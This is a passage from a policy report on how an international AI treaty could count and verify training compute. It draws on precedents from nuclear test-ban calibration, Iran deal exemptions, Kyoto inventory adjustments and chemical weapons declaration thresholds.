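The original protocol already provided for calibration. Each state would hand over geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area. But the protocol would take effect only after ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because the measurements were too uncertain. Many experts also doubted the value of the data, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

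The standard of accuracy also changed. In 1974 American officials accepted a factor of two at 90% confidence, which is about 2.5 at the usual 95%. The Reagan administration later insisted on a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people suspected the administration had picked this number because its preferred instrument could achieve it.

That instrument, CORRTEX, was an electrical cable in a hole drilled beside the one holding the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. CORRTEX required foreign staff and equipment at every test it measured. The study argued that a few such measurements could instead calibrate the seismic method, which would then be just as accurate without foreign staff at each test.

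In 1987, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The two sides decided to compare their methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Scientists from both countries were to measure the yield of the first test, in Nevada on August 17, 1988, according to a statement at the Reagan Library (1988). They did the same at Semipalatinsk on September 14. In a statement that day, also at the Reagan Library, the American government argued that the experiments had shown its yield-measurement method, CORRTEX, to be effective and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use.

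The new protocol of June 1990 largely followed the American preference. According to FAS, it provided for shock-wave measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35. These triggers were a third and about a quarter of the 150-kiloton limit, so a small error in a forecast would not keep inspectors away from a test near the limit. The treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990.

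Scientists could also re-examine the old tests. In 1989, Soviet researchers published yields for past explosions, and Ringdal (1989) compared some of them with recordings from a Norwegian seismic station. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analysed every explosion that international catalogues had reported since 1965 at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site. Sykes later recalculated the magnitudes of explosions there using announced yields from around the world.

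### Iran's heavy water

The 2015 deal between Iran, six world powers and the European Union limited several of Iran's nuclear materials, including heavy water, which some reactors that can produce plutonium need. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could measure the heavy water stock directly. In November 2016 they found 130.1 tonnes, 0.08% over the deal's figure of 130 tonnes.

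The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) reports that the stock reached 130.0 tonnes on October 25 and that the agency's head raised his concern with Iran on November 2. Inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes on November 8. In a letter received the next day, Iran told the agency it was preparing to send 5 tonnes abroad, which would make room for nearly four months of production at the plant's nominal rate.

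The stock had already exceeded the limit once that year, reaching 130.9 tonnes in February. The agency's head told its board that such situations should be avoided to maintain international confidence, according to JURIST's *IAEA* (2016). The State Department (2016) acknowledged a slight excess of 100 kilograms. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Concerns about a Reduction of Transparency in IAEA Reporting* called the overrun intentional but accepted that it did not materially shorten the time Iran would need to make a bomb.

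The text left room to argue that 130 tonnes was not a strict limit. As The Independent pointed out, the deal gave the figure as an estimate of Iran's needs and said that Iran would make any surplus available for export. Before the deal took effect, the Joint Commission (2016), a committee of the deal's parties, approved a plan for Iran to move its surplus abroad while it looked for buyers. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, objected that Iran could in effect exceed the cap by storing large amounts in Oman under its own control.

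### Which uranium counted?

The deal also capped Iran's low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. The IAEA calculates that that amount contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. Reading the cap as 300 kilograms of uranium would set it 48% too high.

Uranium stuck in waste and equipment was a harder problem. When the parties concluded the deal, Iran had more than 100 kilograms of waste containing low-enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL. The Joint Commission decided that contaminated solid waste did not count if the uranium was unrecoverable and Iran did not build or operate a facility to recover it, according to the text the IAEA later circulated.

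Material also remained in the pipes and tanks of a mothballed plant that had turned enriched uranium into powder. Albright and Stricker put the amount at roughly 100 to 200 kilograms. In January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) set out a procedure for excluding it from the count. Iran would flush the equipment with depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, until the output was no more enriched than natural uranium. Once inspectors had verified this, the material left inside would no longer count, provided that for fifteen years from the deal's start Iran did not build or operate a plant that could recover it. The material was also exempt during the flushing, for at most 120 days.

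Iran had been close to the cap. After the decision, its declared stock fell to about half the permitted amount, as Ynetnews reported, largely because the residues no longer counted.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* argued that the uranium might not mix completely, and that Iran could then recover some of it by building a suitable facility. Albright and Stricker also objected to the secrecy of the earlier decisions. A senior official had told them that some Iranian facilities would not have complied on the deal's first day without exemptions. They wanted governments to publish any exemption when they agreed to it.

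The parties published several of the decisions in December 2016, almost a year after making the first ones. The European Union called them mere "clarifications", according to VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities*. That may have been accurate for the waste decisions, but keeping them secret made them look like concessions.

These procedures could not save the deal once the larger bargain failed. The United States withdrew in 2018. From May 2019, Iran abandoned its commitments in stages, and it stopped carrying them out entirely in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025).

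### What a compute treaty could borrow

Joint calibration would transfer well to training compute. American and Chinese inspectors could run the same small training job on a cluster in each country, count its operations with both governments' methods, and trace any difference to its cause. Neither side would have to accept a figure it couldn't check. Each new type of chip or model design might need its own test, just as calibration in one area of rock might not hold in another. Experience with the test ban also suggests calibrating before ratification, because legislators may reject a treaty whose measurements they distrust. The treaty should state the accuracy it requires, so that a government can't demand greater accuracy whenever a better instrument appears.

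An allowance for accidents suits compute less well than nuclear tests, because a developer can watch the count during training and stop before the limit, while nobody can stop a nuclear explosion halfway. Like the procedural safe harbour described earlier, the allowance should therefore cover later corrections to a count, not decisions to continue training. A fixed number of excused breaches a year would also work badly if one country had hundreds of runs near the limit and another had five. A treaty could instead excuse a percentage of runs, and define a slight breach as, say, less than 5% over the limit.

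The condition attached to the Iranian residues would also suit abandoned training runs. A technical body could exclude their compute from later totals as long as the developer did not reuse the saved weights. To avoid the suspicion that the Joint Commission attracted, the body should rule on an exclusion before a developer needs it to stay within the limit, and publish the general rule even when the details of a run are secret.

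A small excess of training compute would be harder to correct than an excess in Iran's stockpiles. Iran could ship out surplus heavy water or dilute its enriched uranium, and inspectors could then measure the stock again. A developer can't reliably remove the last 3% of training from a model. It could return to an earlier checkpoint, but, as with abandoned runs, a copy of the later weights might survive.

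The greatest difference is who holds the evidence. Seismic waves from a Soviet test reached instruments in other countries whether Moscow cooperated or not, and scientists outside the US government could use the recordings to challenge US accusations. A training run leaves no comparable signal that would let a distant observer count operations. Most of the evidence is in records that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Seismologists could also correct their estimates years later because the recordings still existed. To make that possible for compute, inspectors would have to secure the records during the run and keep them for as long as a state might dispute the count.

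## How do climate treaties correct uncertain national figures?

If inspectors fail to secure a developer's records in time, the technical body has to choose a compute figure without them. Climate negotiators wrote detailed rules for handling this kind of problem under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. When a country's figure was missing or badly supported, reviewers could make a "conservative adjustment" by using a figure that erred against the country.

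### How an inventory is built

Nobody measures a country's total emissions directly. Each government compiles an inventory, a list of emission sources with an estimate for each, and reports it under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), Kyoto's parent treaty. The basic formula is:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure the amount of an activity that causes emissions, such as the litres of diesel a country's drivers bought. The emission factor is the amount of gas each unit of activity releases. Burning a litre of diesel produces about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so burning a billion litres produces about 2.7 million tonnes.

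Governments must also state how uncertain their estimates are. The uncertainty of national totals is generally 3–8%, according to *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* (Pulles, 2016).

A hardware-based estimate of training compute has the same form. Chip-hours are the activity data, and the operations a chip performs in an hour (its peak speed times its utilisation) are the emission factor. In both cases the factor can be much harder to determine than the activity. The nitrous oxide from a litre of diesel, for example, depends on the engine and its catalytic converter, much as utilisation depends on the software and the cluster. The carbon dioxide is easier to estimate because it depends on the carbon in the fuel, which hardly varies.

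### From a question to an adjustment

Each year an international team of experts reviewed each country's inventory. The UNFCCC rules, which the Kyoto Protocol's members adopted in Montreal in 2005, gave the team and the government a fixed timetable.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The team lists the problems it has found | 25 weeks from the inventory's due date |
| The government answers and may revise its estimates | 6 weeks |
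| The team calculates any adjustments and sends a draft report | 8 weeks |
| The government accepts or rejects the adjustments | 4 weeks |
| The team completes its report | 4 weeks |

A government that did not reply in the fourth step accepted the adjustment by default. If a government objected, the dispute went to the treaty's Compliance Committee.

The team could adjust a government's figures only if an estimate was missing or the government had departed from the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Uncertainty alone was not a reason for an adjustment, so a figure that might be wrong by a factor of two would stand if the government had followed the approved method and documented it.

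A government could mark data as confidential, but it still had to show the review team enough to check the estimate. If it refused, the team had to assume that the government had not followed the IPCC's methods.

The team was supposed to change as little as possible. If only the emission factor was faulty, the team replaced it and kept the country's activity data. To replace a whole estimate, the team normally started with the IPCC's simplest method and default values. If that wasn't possible, it could extend the country's own earlier figures, use a related quantity such as economic output, infer one gas from another, or take an average from similar countries. Under the guidance, simple extrapolation was the most appropriate method if a country had a reliable series with no more than two years missing.

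### The conservativeness factors

The team then multiplied its replacement by a conservativeness factor, which depended on how uncertain that kind of figure was.

| Uncertainty of the figure | Band used in the calculation | Factor for emissions in 2008–2012 | Factor for emissions in the base year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10% to 30% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30% to 50% | 40% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
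| Over 50% to 100% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

According to the guidance, these factors are the 75th and 25th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The guidance doesn't include the formula, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose an uncertainty of *u* means that the upper end of the 95% range is 1 + *u* times the central estimate. On the logarithmic scale, that end is 1.96 standard errors above the centre, and the 75th percentile is 0.674 standard errors above it. The factor is therefore (1 + *u*)^(0.674/1.96), or about (1 + *u*)^0.344. For the 40% band, the factor is 1.4^0.344 ≈ 1.12. The same formula reproduces the other four factors for 2008–2012, and dividing 1 by each factor gives the base-year factors.

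Suppose a country produces 4 million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, in 2009. It reports emissions of 1.80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, using its own emission factor of 0.45 tonnes per tonne of clinker, but it can't document that factor. The team substitutes a default of 0.51, which raises the estimate to 2.04 million tonnes. It then multiplies this by 1.06, the conservativeness factor for cement emission factors, to get an adjusted estimate of 2.16 million tonnes. Two thirds of the increase comes from the better-supported emission factor and one third from deliberate caution.

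For the base year, usually 1990, a cautious correction lowers the estimate. Kyoto set each country's allowance as a percentage of its base-year emissions, so a government gained by overstating them. If the country had reported 2.20 million tonnes from the same amount of clinker in 1990, the team would have cut the estimate to 4 × 0.51 × 0.94, or 1.92 million tonnes. With a target of 92% of base-year emissions, the country's allowance for the five years would have fallen by about 1.3 million tonnes.

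An adjustment could never work in a country's favour. If the calculation gave a lower figure than the country had reported for 2009, or a higher one for 1990, the reported figure stood. A base-year adjustment became permanent once the allowance was set. For later years, a country could replace an adjustment by submitting an acceptable estimate of its own, no later than with its inventory for 2012.

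The added caution was mild, because at the 75th percentile there is still a one in four chance that the true figure is higher than the adjusted one. The guarded acceptance rule described earlier for compute allowed only a 5% chance of that kind of error.

### What an adjustment could cost

Adjustments raised the emissions a country had to cover with its allowance. They could also make it ineligible to trade the emission credits that countries could use to meet their targets. Under decision 15/CMP.1, also adopted in Montreal, a country became ineligible if adjustments raised its total by more than 7% in any one year, or if the yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the commitment period. It could also lose eligibility if reviewers adjusted the same major source in three successive years and that source made up at least 2% of its emissions.

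Slovakia's adjustments were much smaller. UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012) describes fourteen that reviewers recommended for 2008 and 2009, which together raised the country's total by 0.8% in each year. Nine concerned road transport, because Slovakia had not explained the values it entered in a standard computer model of vehicle emissions, though the reviewers had not shown that the resulting figures were wrong. The other five concerned industrial gases used in products such as foam, fire extinguishers and aerosols. Slovakia had reported that these emissions did not occur, but the reviewers thought this unlikely because neighbouring countries with similar economies had them.

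Slovakia rejected all fourteen adjustments, so the dispute went to the enforcement branch of the Compliance Committee, a panel of legal experts. The branch invited two technical experts, one of whom had served on the review team. At a hearing in July 2012, Slovakia finally explained its transport model, and the experts agreed that the nine transport adjustments were no longer necessary. Slovakia accepted the other five.

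The branch still declared Slovakia in non-compliance because of how it produced its inventory. According to UNFCCC's *Final decision* (2012), the system depended too heavily on individual outside experts and their personal contacts. The invited experts considered the adjustments a symptom of this problem and said Slovakia would have avoided them by answering adequately during the review. Slovakia kept its trading rights but had to submit a plan to correct the problem.

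The process was slow. UNFCCC's *The compliance procedure with respect to Slovakia* (2013) shows that the final decision came sixteen months after Slovakia submitted the inventory, and that the branch took almost another year to close the case. By contrast, the MIRI draft gives a government five days to clarify a disputed training run.

Croatia's dispute was about a counting rule. Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, relying on a decision that countries had made under Kyoto's parent convention. Its target was 95% of base-year emissions, so the addition would have raised its allowance by about 16.6 million tonnes over five years. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol* describes the question as whether that decision allowed Croatia to issue more credits under Kyoto. A conservativeness factor could not settle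 this question because nobody was disputing a measurement.

The enforcement branch ruled against Croatia in November 2009 and barred it from the carbon market. Croatia appealed, then withdrew the appeal in August 2011 (IISD, 2011). Three months later, it offered to withdraw its disagreement with the reviewers. UNFCCC records show that the branch wanted Croatia to have the reviewers' figure entered in the official accounts. Croatia regained its eligibility in February 2012.

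### Did the threat improve the figures?

Case records are a poor guide to how often the threat of an adjustment worked, because a government that corrected its figure in time avoided both the adjustment and a dispute. Slovakia's case is mixed evidence. The country eventually gave a satisfactory explanation, but only at a formal hearing, after ignoring easier opportunities.

Pulles compared successive estimates of each developed country's 2008 emissions, submitted from 2010 to 2014. Outside land use and forestry, most changes to sector estimates were between 0.03% and 3%, with about as many decreases as increases. The changes generally stayed within the stated uncertainty, so he could not show that later estimates were closer to the truth. For land use and forestry, the estimates varied so much that some countries reported net emissions in one submission and net absorption in another.

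Correcting understated emissions should have raised the estimates for 2008. They didn't rise, which suggests that reviewers corrected little deliberate under-reporting. But a government that expected a review may have been more careful from the start, and a comparison of successive submissions can't detect that. By 2010 countries had also been through several years of reviews, so the largest corrections may have come earlier.

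Pulles estimates that the reviews took about 4,000 working days a year for some 40 countries, based on a survey that 46 of about 200 reviewers and officials answered. A review that included a visit to the country took about 150 working days, and one at the UN's offices in Bonn took 83. He proposes that reviewers ignore any problem that would change a total by less than a half or a third of its uncertainty, if the country's system for producing the inventory is sound.

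### Softer review under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no conservative adjustments. Countries set their own targets, and Article 13 requires the review of their reports to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Expert teams can point out where a government should improve its methods, but they can't replace its figures with their own. A separate compliance committee also works without penalties.

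Countries had until the end of 2024 to submit their first reports under this system, which left the first round of reviews for 2025 and 2026. The UN secretariat also still reviews developed countries' inventories under the parent convention. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025) reports on the latest cycle.

The Paris Agreement covers about 190 countries, while Kyoto's reviewers had to examine only about 40. Pulles calculated that reviewing all the Paris countries every two years with Kyoto's methods would double the workload, and he doubted that governments would pay for it.

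Under a compute treaty, advice without adjustments to reported figures could help developers keep better records. It would not be enough for a disputed run near the limit, because the technical body would need a figure to decide whether training could continue.

### A declaration with missing utilisation logs

Suppose a developer declares that a finished training run used 700,000 H100-hours at 36% utilisation, or 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit of 10^24. The cloud provider's bills confirm the hours, and both sides accept that the chips did nothing else, but the developer has no utilisation logs.

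Under a procedure like Kyoto's, the technical body would first ask the developer for the logs and a revised estimate. If the developer couldn't provide either, the body would keep the chip-hours and the peak speed, since neither is in doubt, and replace only the utilisation figure. The table applies Kyoto's factors to three possible replacements. The first comes from the developer's earlier runs, whose logs survive. The other two are the midpoints of the ranges given earlier, from Epoch AI and from Erben and colleagues, and the table treats each range as the uncertainty.

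| Source of the replacement | Central figure | Uncertainty | Factor | Adjusted utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's earlier runs | 37% | Under 10% | 1.02 | 37.7% | 9.4 × 10^23 |
| Range of 30–50% | 40% | 25% | 1.06 | 42.4% | 1.06 × 10^24 |
| Range of 20–60% | 40% | 50% | 1.12 | 44.8% | 1.12 × 10^24 |

The run stays under the limit only if the technical body uses the developer's own record. A treaty would therefore have to rank the methods in advance, as Kyoto's guidance did. Preferring data from a developer's earlier runs would reward good record-keeping, but a new developer would have no such data and could only use the default.

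Partial logs would greatly reduce the adjustment. If logs were missing for a third of the chip-hours and showed 36% utilisation for the rest, the body would adjust only that third. Even with the harshest figure in the table, the total would be 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Kyoto's mild factors could reward a developer for deleting its logs. If the chips achieved 50% utilisation, the run took about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would be better off with the adjusted count of 1.12 × 10^24. A government with a missing estimate may not know the true figure, but a developer that deletes its logs has probably read them. Kyoto's guidance let reviewers depart from the standard factor if they believed the result was not conservative, and a technical body would need the same power.

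The body could instead use the 95th percentile. For the widest range, that would raise the factor from 1.12 to about 1.33 and the adjusted utilisation to 53%, giving a count of 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP. Deleting logs would then rarely benefit a developer. But the count would be almost 50% too high for a developer that had lost its logs by accident and whose chips achieved 36%.

Reviewers choose an adjusted figure to err on the high side, so it should be used only to decide whether a developer may go on training the model, not to find a violation. If the treaty also had a guard band, the body would need to avoid allowing for the same uncertainty twice. Losing the logs could be a separate, lesser breach, much as Slovakia's failings in producing its inventory were separate from its emissions. Kyoto's rule on repeated adjustments would also carry over well. For example, a developer whose logs went missing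 in three successive runs could lose permission for a fourth.

### Where the comparison fails

The Kyoto Protocol could use rough corrections because a country could make up for them later. Each country's target covered five years of emissions, and after the final review the country had 100 days to buy credits for any shortfall. Any remaining shortfall, plus 30%, was deducted from its allowance for the next period. A compute treaty could similarly subtract 1.3 times any excess from the limit on a developer's next run. That would deter small excesses, but the model from the first run would still exist.

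Independent errors also partly cancel in national totals. Pulles notes that adding ten equally uncertain sectors would reduce the relative error by a factor of about three, the square root of ten. Cancellation reduces the error in a training run's compute count much less, because most of that error usually comes from utilisation alone.

Pulles points out that Kyoto's reviewers never faced a close case, because no country's target fell within the uncertainty of its inventory. He adds that no team could have settled such a case on scientific grounds. Uncertainty did not affect whether a country had met its target, so a country with emissions 1% over would have missed it even if its inventory had an error of 5%. Under a compute ban, developers would aim close enough to the limit to fall within the uncertainty of their compute counts. Pulles's proposal to ignore small problems would save time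 on runs far below the limit, but a small problem could decide whether a run near the limit was legal.

Workload could also become a constraint. If each of 200 runs a year took 83 working days of reviewers' time, as a review in Bonn does, the technical body would need about 75 full-time reviewers. Many runs would be simpler to check than a national inventory, but the inspectors would have much less time for each.

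Secrecy is the other large difference. The IPCC publishes its methods and default values, and international agencies publish energy statistics that reviewers can compare with a country's own. A review team that needed an average from similar countries could use inventories that other teams had already reviewed. AI developers, by contrast, regard their utilisation figures and training methods as trade secrets, and the experts best able to judge them may work for competitors. Kyoto's reviewers also had to keep confidential data secret, even after leaving the team, but leaking a country's cement emissions would do far less damage than leaking details of a new training method.

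A technical body could still publish default utilisation figures for each type of chip and training, averaged over the runs it had inspected. With enough runs in each category, these averages would not reveal any one company's figure. In the first years it would have inspected few runs, so its defaults would be uncertain and its conservativeness factors large.

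## Would a declaration band below the limit prevent disputes?

The main advantage of a declaration band is that the technical body and the developer can agree on a method of counting before the run starts. The body would then seldom need default figures for missing logs. Runs in the band are lawful, but the developer has to declare them in advance, with an estimate of the total and the method behind it. If an inspector thinks the method leaves out a tenth of the operations, the two sides can argue about it while the developer can still shrink the run. Because nobody has breached the treaty yet, conceding would do little harm to either side.

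### The published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals in July 2026. Four set compute thresholds: the MIRI draft; Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and a plan for a "compute pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues. The table also lists the thresholds from the original text of an older draft treaty, in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

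| Proposal | Band starts at | Limit | Duties inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, approval and monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | Registration and reports of compute used |
| Miotti | 10^21 | 10^24 | Regulation and safeguards |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None listed | 10^25 | None listed |

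The last row is uncertain. The survey lists 10^25 as a ban, but the paper's discussion of thresholds gives it only as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the survey may reflect what the group intended.

Proposals with the same thresholds can still classify the same run differently. The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human count the training of a distilled model's teacher, but not discarded trial models. A student model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to be registered if its teacher had used 10^25, but would fall below the band under a rule that ignored teachers.

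### How wide does the band have to be?

Suppose a developer plans a run just below the band and so doesn't declare it. The band is wide enough if even the highest recount of that run stays under the limit. A recount could exceed the plan because of measurement error, a broader counting rule, or growth in the run after the developer made its estimate. In the worst case all three raise the count, and their factors multiply.

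The table below uses a factor of two for measurement, the figure Erben and colleagues cite. The broadest counting rule gave the invented model discussed earlier a total 3.4 times that of the narrowest. Growth is harder to quantify because developers rarely publish how far a run outgrew its plan. Erben and colleagues propose that developers file a minimum and a maximum duration, and a filing of 20 to 30 days would allow a run to grow by half.

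| Source of the difference | Rule unsettled, poor records | Rule settled, good records |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 2 | 1.28 |
| Counting rule | 3.4 | 1 |
| Growth after the estimate | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Combined factor | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Start of the band, for a limit of 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^23 |

The factor of 1.28 comes from the 15% standard error used earlier, at 95% confidence. On these figures, a band starting at a tenth of the limit would be enough even if the parties never settled the counting rule. With a clear rule, the band could start at about half the limit.

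The three proposals with 100-fold bands therefore leave a wide margin, and part of that margin would cover distillation. In the earlier distillation example, counting the teacher multiplied the student's total by 14, which raises the combined factor to 43. But no band is wide enough for every case, because a very small student can learn from a very large teacher. A treaty that counted teachers would need a separate duty to declare them.

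Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose 10^22 to be high enough that hobbyists would not pass it by accident, and low enough that inspectors would see enough medium-sized runs to notice if algorithms were improving despite the treaty's research restrictions. They did not have counting errors in mind, but the second aim is a reason to keep a wide band even when a narrow one would settle disputes over the count.

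### When does a developer know its total?

A declaration is useful only if its estimate is reasonably firm. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer typically knows at each stage.

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size, maximum compute available |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary plan |
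| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested settings, better compute estimates |
| Committing chips | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual utilisation |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final total |

They describe the final total as known with "complete certainty", which is too strong given the factor of two they cite elsewhere. For the EU, they recommend notification when the developer commits its chips. By then the developer can give the number of chips for each phase, the utilisation it expects based on its experiments, the number formats and the assumptions behind its estimate.

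Filing two weeks before a run is late under a treaty that makes the developer wait for permission. In the version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, the inspecting agency has 30 days to respond and can extend that period by giving notice. If it does neither, the run counts as approved. A developer that filed two weeks before its planned start could have 1,600 H100s idle for sixteen days. At $1.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $920,000, nearly as much as MIRI's estimate for a whole run at the limit.

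Filing in two steps would avoid most of the delay. The developer could submit its counting method one to three months ahead, when it knows the architecture and the training plan, and get the kind of advance ruling suggested earlier. It would then file the final numbers when it committed its chips, and inspectors would only have to check those numbers against the agreed method.

Some training has no clear moment of commitment. A developer may update a model continuously, or start a large reinforcement learning run on an existing model with little preparation. Erben and colleagues suggest that in such cases notification could be due when the developer commits to a programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

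### Reports and stops during the run

Once training starts, measurements can replace the estimate. Suppose the technical body approves a budget of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,600 H100s and sets an automatic stop at 9.5 × 10^23, which leaves room for a 3% standard error. The run takes about 16.5 days at 40% utilisation.

| Point in the plan | Day | Report or action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | Compare the chips' counters with the declared operations per token |
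| 50% | 8 | Update the forecast of the final total |
| 80% | 13 | Confirm the finishing point |
| 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, if the run overshoots | 17 | Automatic stop |

At the first report, the counters might show 6.4 operations per weight per token instead of the declared 6. At that rate, the run would finish at 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, past the stop. The developer could return to its budget by dropping about 7% of the remaining text. If it disputed the counters, the argument would be over whether it had used 9.0 or 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, both less than a tenth of the limit.

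Early warning also protects the model, because stopping a training run without notice would cut off its last phase, when the learning rate falls and much of the final improvement happens.

A large cluster could train too fast for this schedule to work. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in seven hours, before inspectors had time to review the first report. The approval could therefore also cap the number of chips. At the same utilisation, about 2,900 H100s would take a day to perform each tenth of the limit.

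Several proposals would have the hardware itself stop a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which each chip receives a fixed budget of operations and shuts down or slows severely when the budget runs out, unless an outside authority renews the licence. They expect a firmware version could be ready within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. Tamper-proof caps would take several years of research. Keep the Future Human suggests licensing training in small increments, so that a regulator can halt a run by not renewing the licence.

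Like the chips' counters, such a budget would include work that the counting rule excludes. Al Ramiah and colleagues quote a more ambitious design in which secure processors attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the computation that went into it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give a per-model count, which would leave out abandoned branches because they contributed nothing to the final weights. However, a developer could still evade caps on individual chips by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

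### Declaration thresholds for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses quantities to decide who must declare chemicals and who must accept inspectors. It divides chemicals into schedules, and a British site that produces more than 100 kilograms a year of a chemical in Schedule 2, part A, must declare it, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Routine inspection starts at one tonne, according to NACWC, India's authority for the convention, which says that inspection thresholds are generally ten times those for declaration.

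Under the British guidance, companies add up production across a whole site. Three plants making 20, 25 and 15 kilograms together make 60, so the site has nothing to declare. But a company could not avoid a declaration by dividing 150 kilograms among the same three plants. Adding up the compute from all runs on the same model would catch small updates in the same way.

Mixtures caused much more trouble than quantities. A site that handles 2.4 tonnes of a product containing 5% of a Schedule 2A chemical handles 120 kilograms of that chemical, which is over the threshold if such weak mixtures count. The convention left that question to later guidelines, which were to consider how easily someone could recover the chemical and how much of it there was. Two years after the convention took effect, members were still discussing the missing rules in *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals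 in Low Concentrations* (1999), from the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention. They did not agree on limits for the 2A chemicals until the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009).

National implementation took even longer. In a 2023 rule, summarised in the Federal Register, the United States lowered its concentration threshold to bring it closer to the guidelines. The OPCW was still checking on members' progress in July 2025 (*Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*, 2025).

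The mixture problem closely resembles the question of how much training text must come from a teacher model before the model trained on it counts as a student. In both cases the quantity threshold looked precise, but drafters had not decided how to treat a diluted ingredient. A declaration band would not have helped the chemical inspectors, because companies in different countries disagreed about whether they were in it. Compute negotiators would do better to settle the counting rule before the treaty takes effect than to promise guidelines later.

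Under the convention, a plant that unavoidably makes certain prohibited chemicals as a by-product does not count as a weapons production facility if those chemicals are no more than 3% of its output and the plant accepts declaration and inspection, according to legal text published by NACWC. A compute treaty could likewise excuse a late correction of a few per cent only if the developer had declared the run.

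The precedent is limited because the convention doesn't cap Schedule 2 production for peaceful purposes. A chemical company just over a threshold has to file declarations or accept inspections, but it doesn't face a ban at a slightly higher level of production, so it has less reason to contest the count.

### What a band would cost

Under the MIRI draft, the US and Chinese governments both receive the information declared about a training run. The version on If Anyone Builds It would keep that information from other states unless the agency found a violation. This protects developers better, but a rival government that never saw the counting method would have no reason to accept the count if it later suspected a breach.

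Approval itself can also be disputed. The MIRI draft doesn't require the American and Chinese inspectors to give reasons for refusing a run. An inspector could block a competitor's run by insisting on an unusually broad count. Requiring written reasons and a deadline would make that harder.

The workload depends mostly on where the band starts. If a run at the limit costs a million dollars, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $10,000, so university groups could afford many of them. If every tenfold drop in size brought ten times as many runs, and there were 100 runs a year between 10^23 and 10^24, there would be 1,000 between 10^22 and 10^23. It would help to borrow the chemical convention's two steps, with developers sending a short notice for runs above 10^22 and inspectors reserving full review for those above 10^23, which is also about where the widest counting disagreements could start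 to matter. This would weaken the check on whether smaller runs used only approved techniques.

A declaration band adds a second threshold that can be disputed, since a developer may count 9 × 10^21 FLOP where an inspector counts 1.1 × 10^22. Such disputes should be minor, because a late declaration can settle them and a cautious developer can avoid them by declaring the run anyway. But the draft's presumption about superintelligence applies to unauthorised development that violates "the limits described in Article IV", and Article IV contains the declaration threshold as well as the ban, so a missed declaration could trigger the presumption. The treaty should explicitly rule this out.

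Some developers would stay just under the band to avoid the paperwork, a pattern economists call bunching. French firms take on extra legal duties at 50 employees, and the number of firms falls sharply at that size, with a cluster just below it. Some of those firms may have stopped hiring, while others may under-report their staff. Compute thresholds likewise encourage developers to limit their training compute or under-report it. Developers also have technical options that employers lack, such as the loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe.

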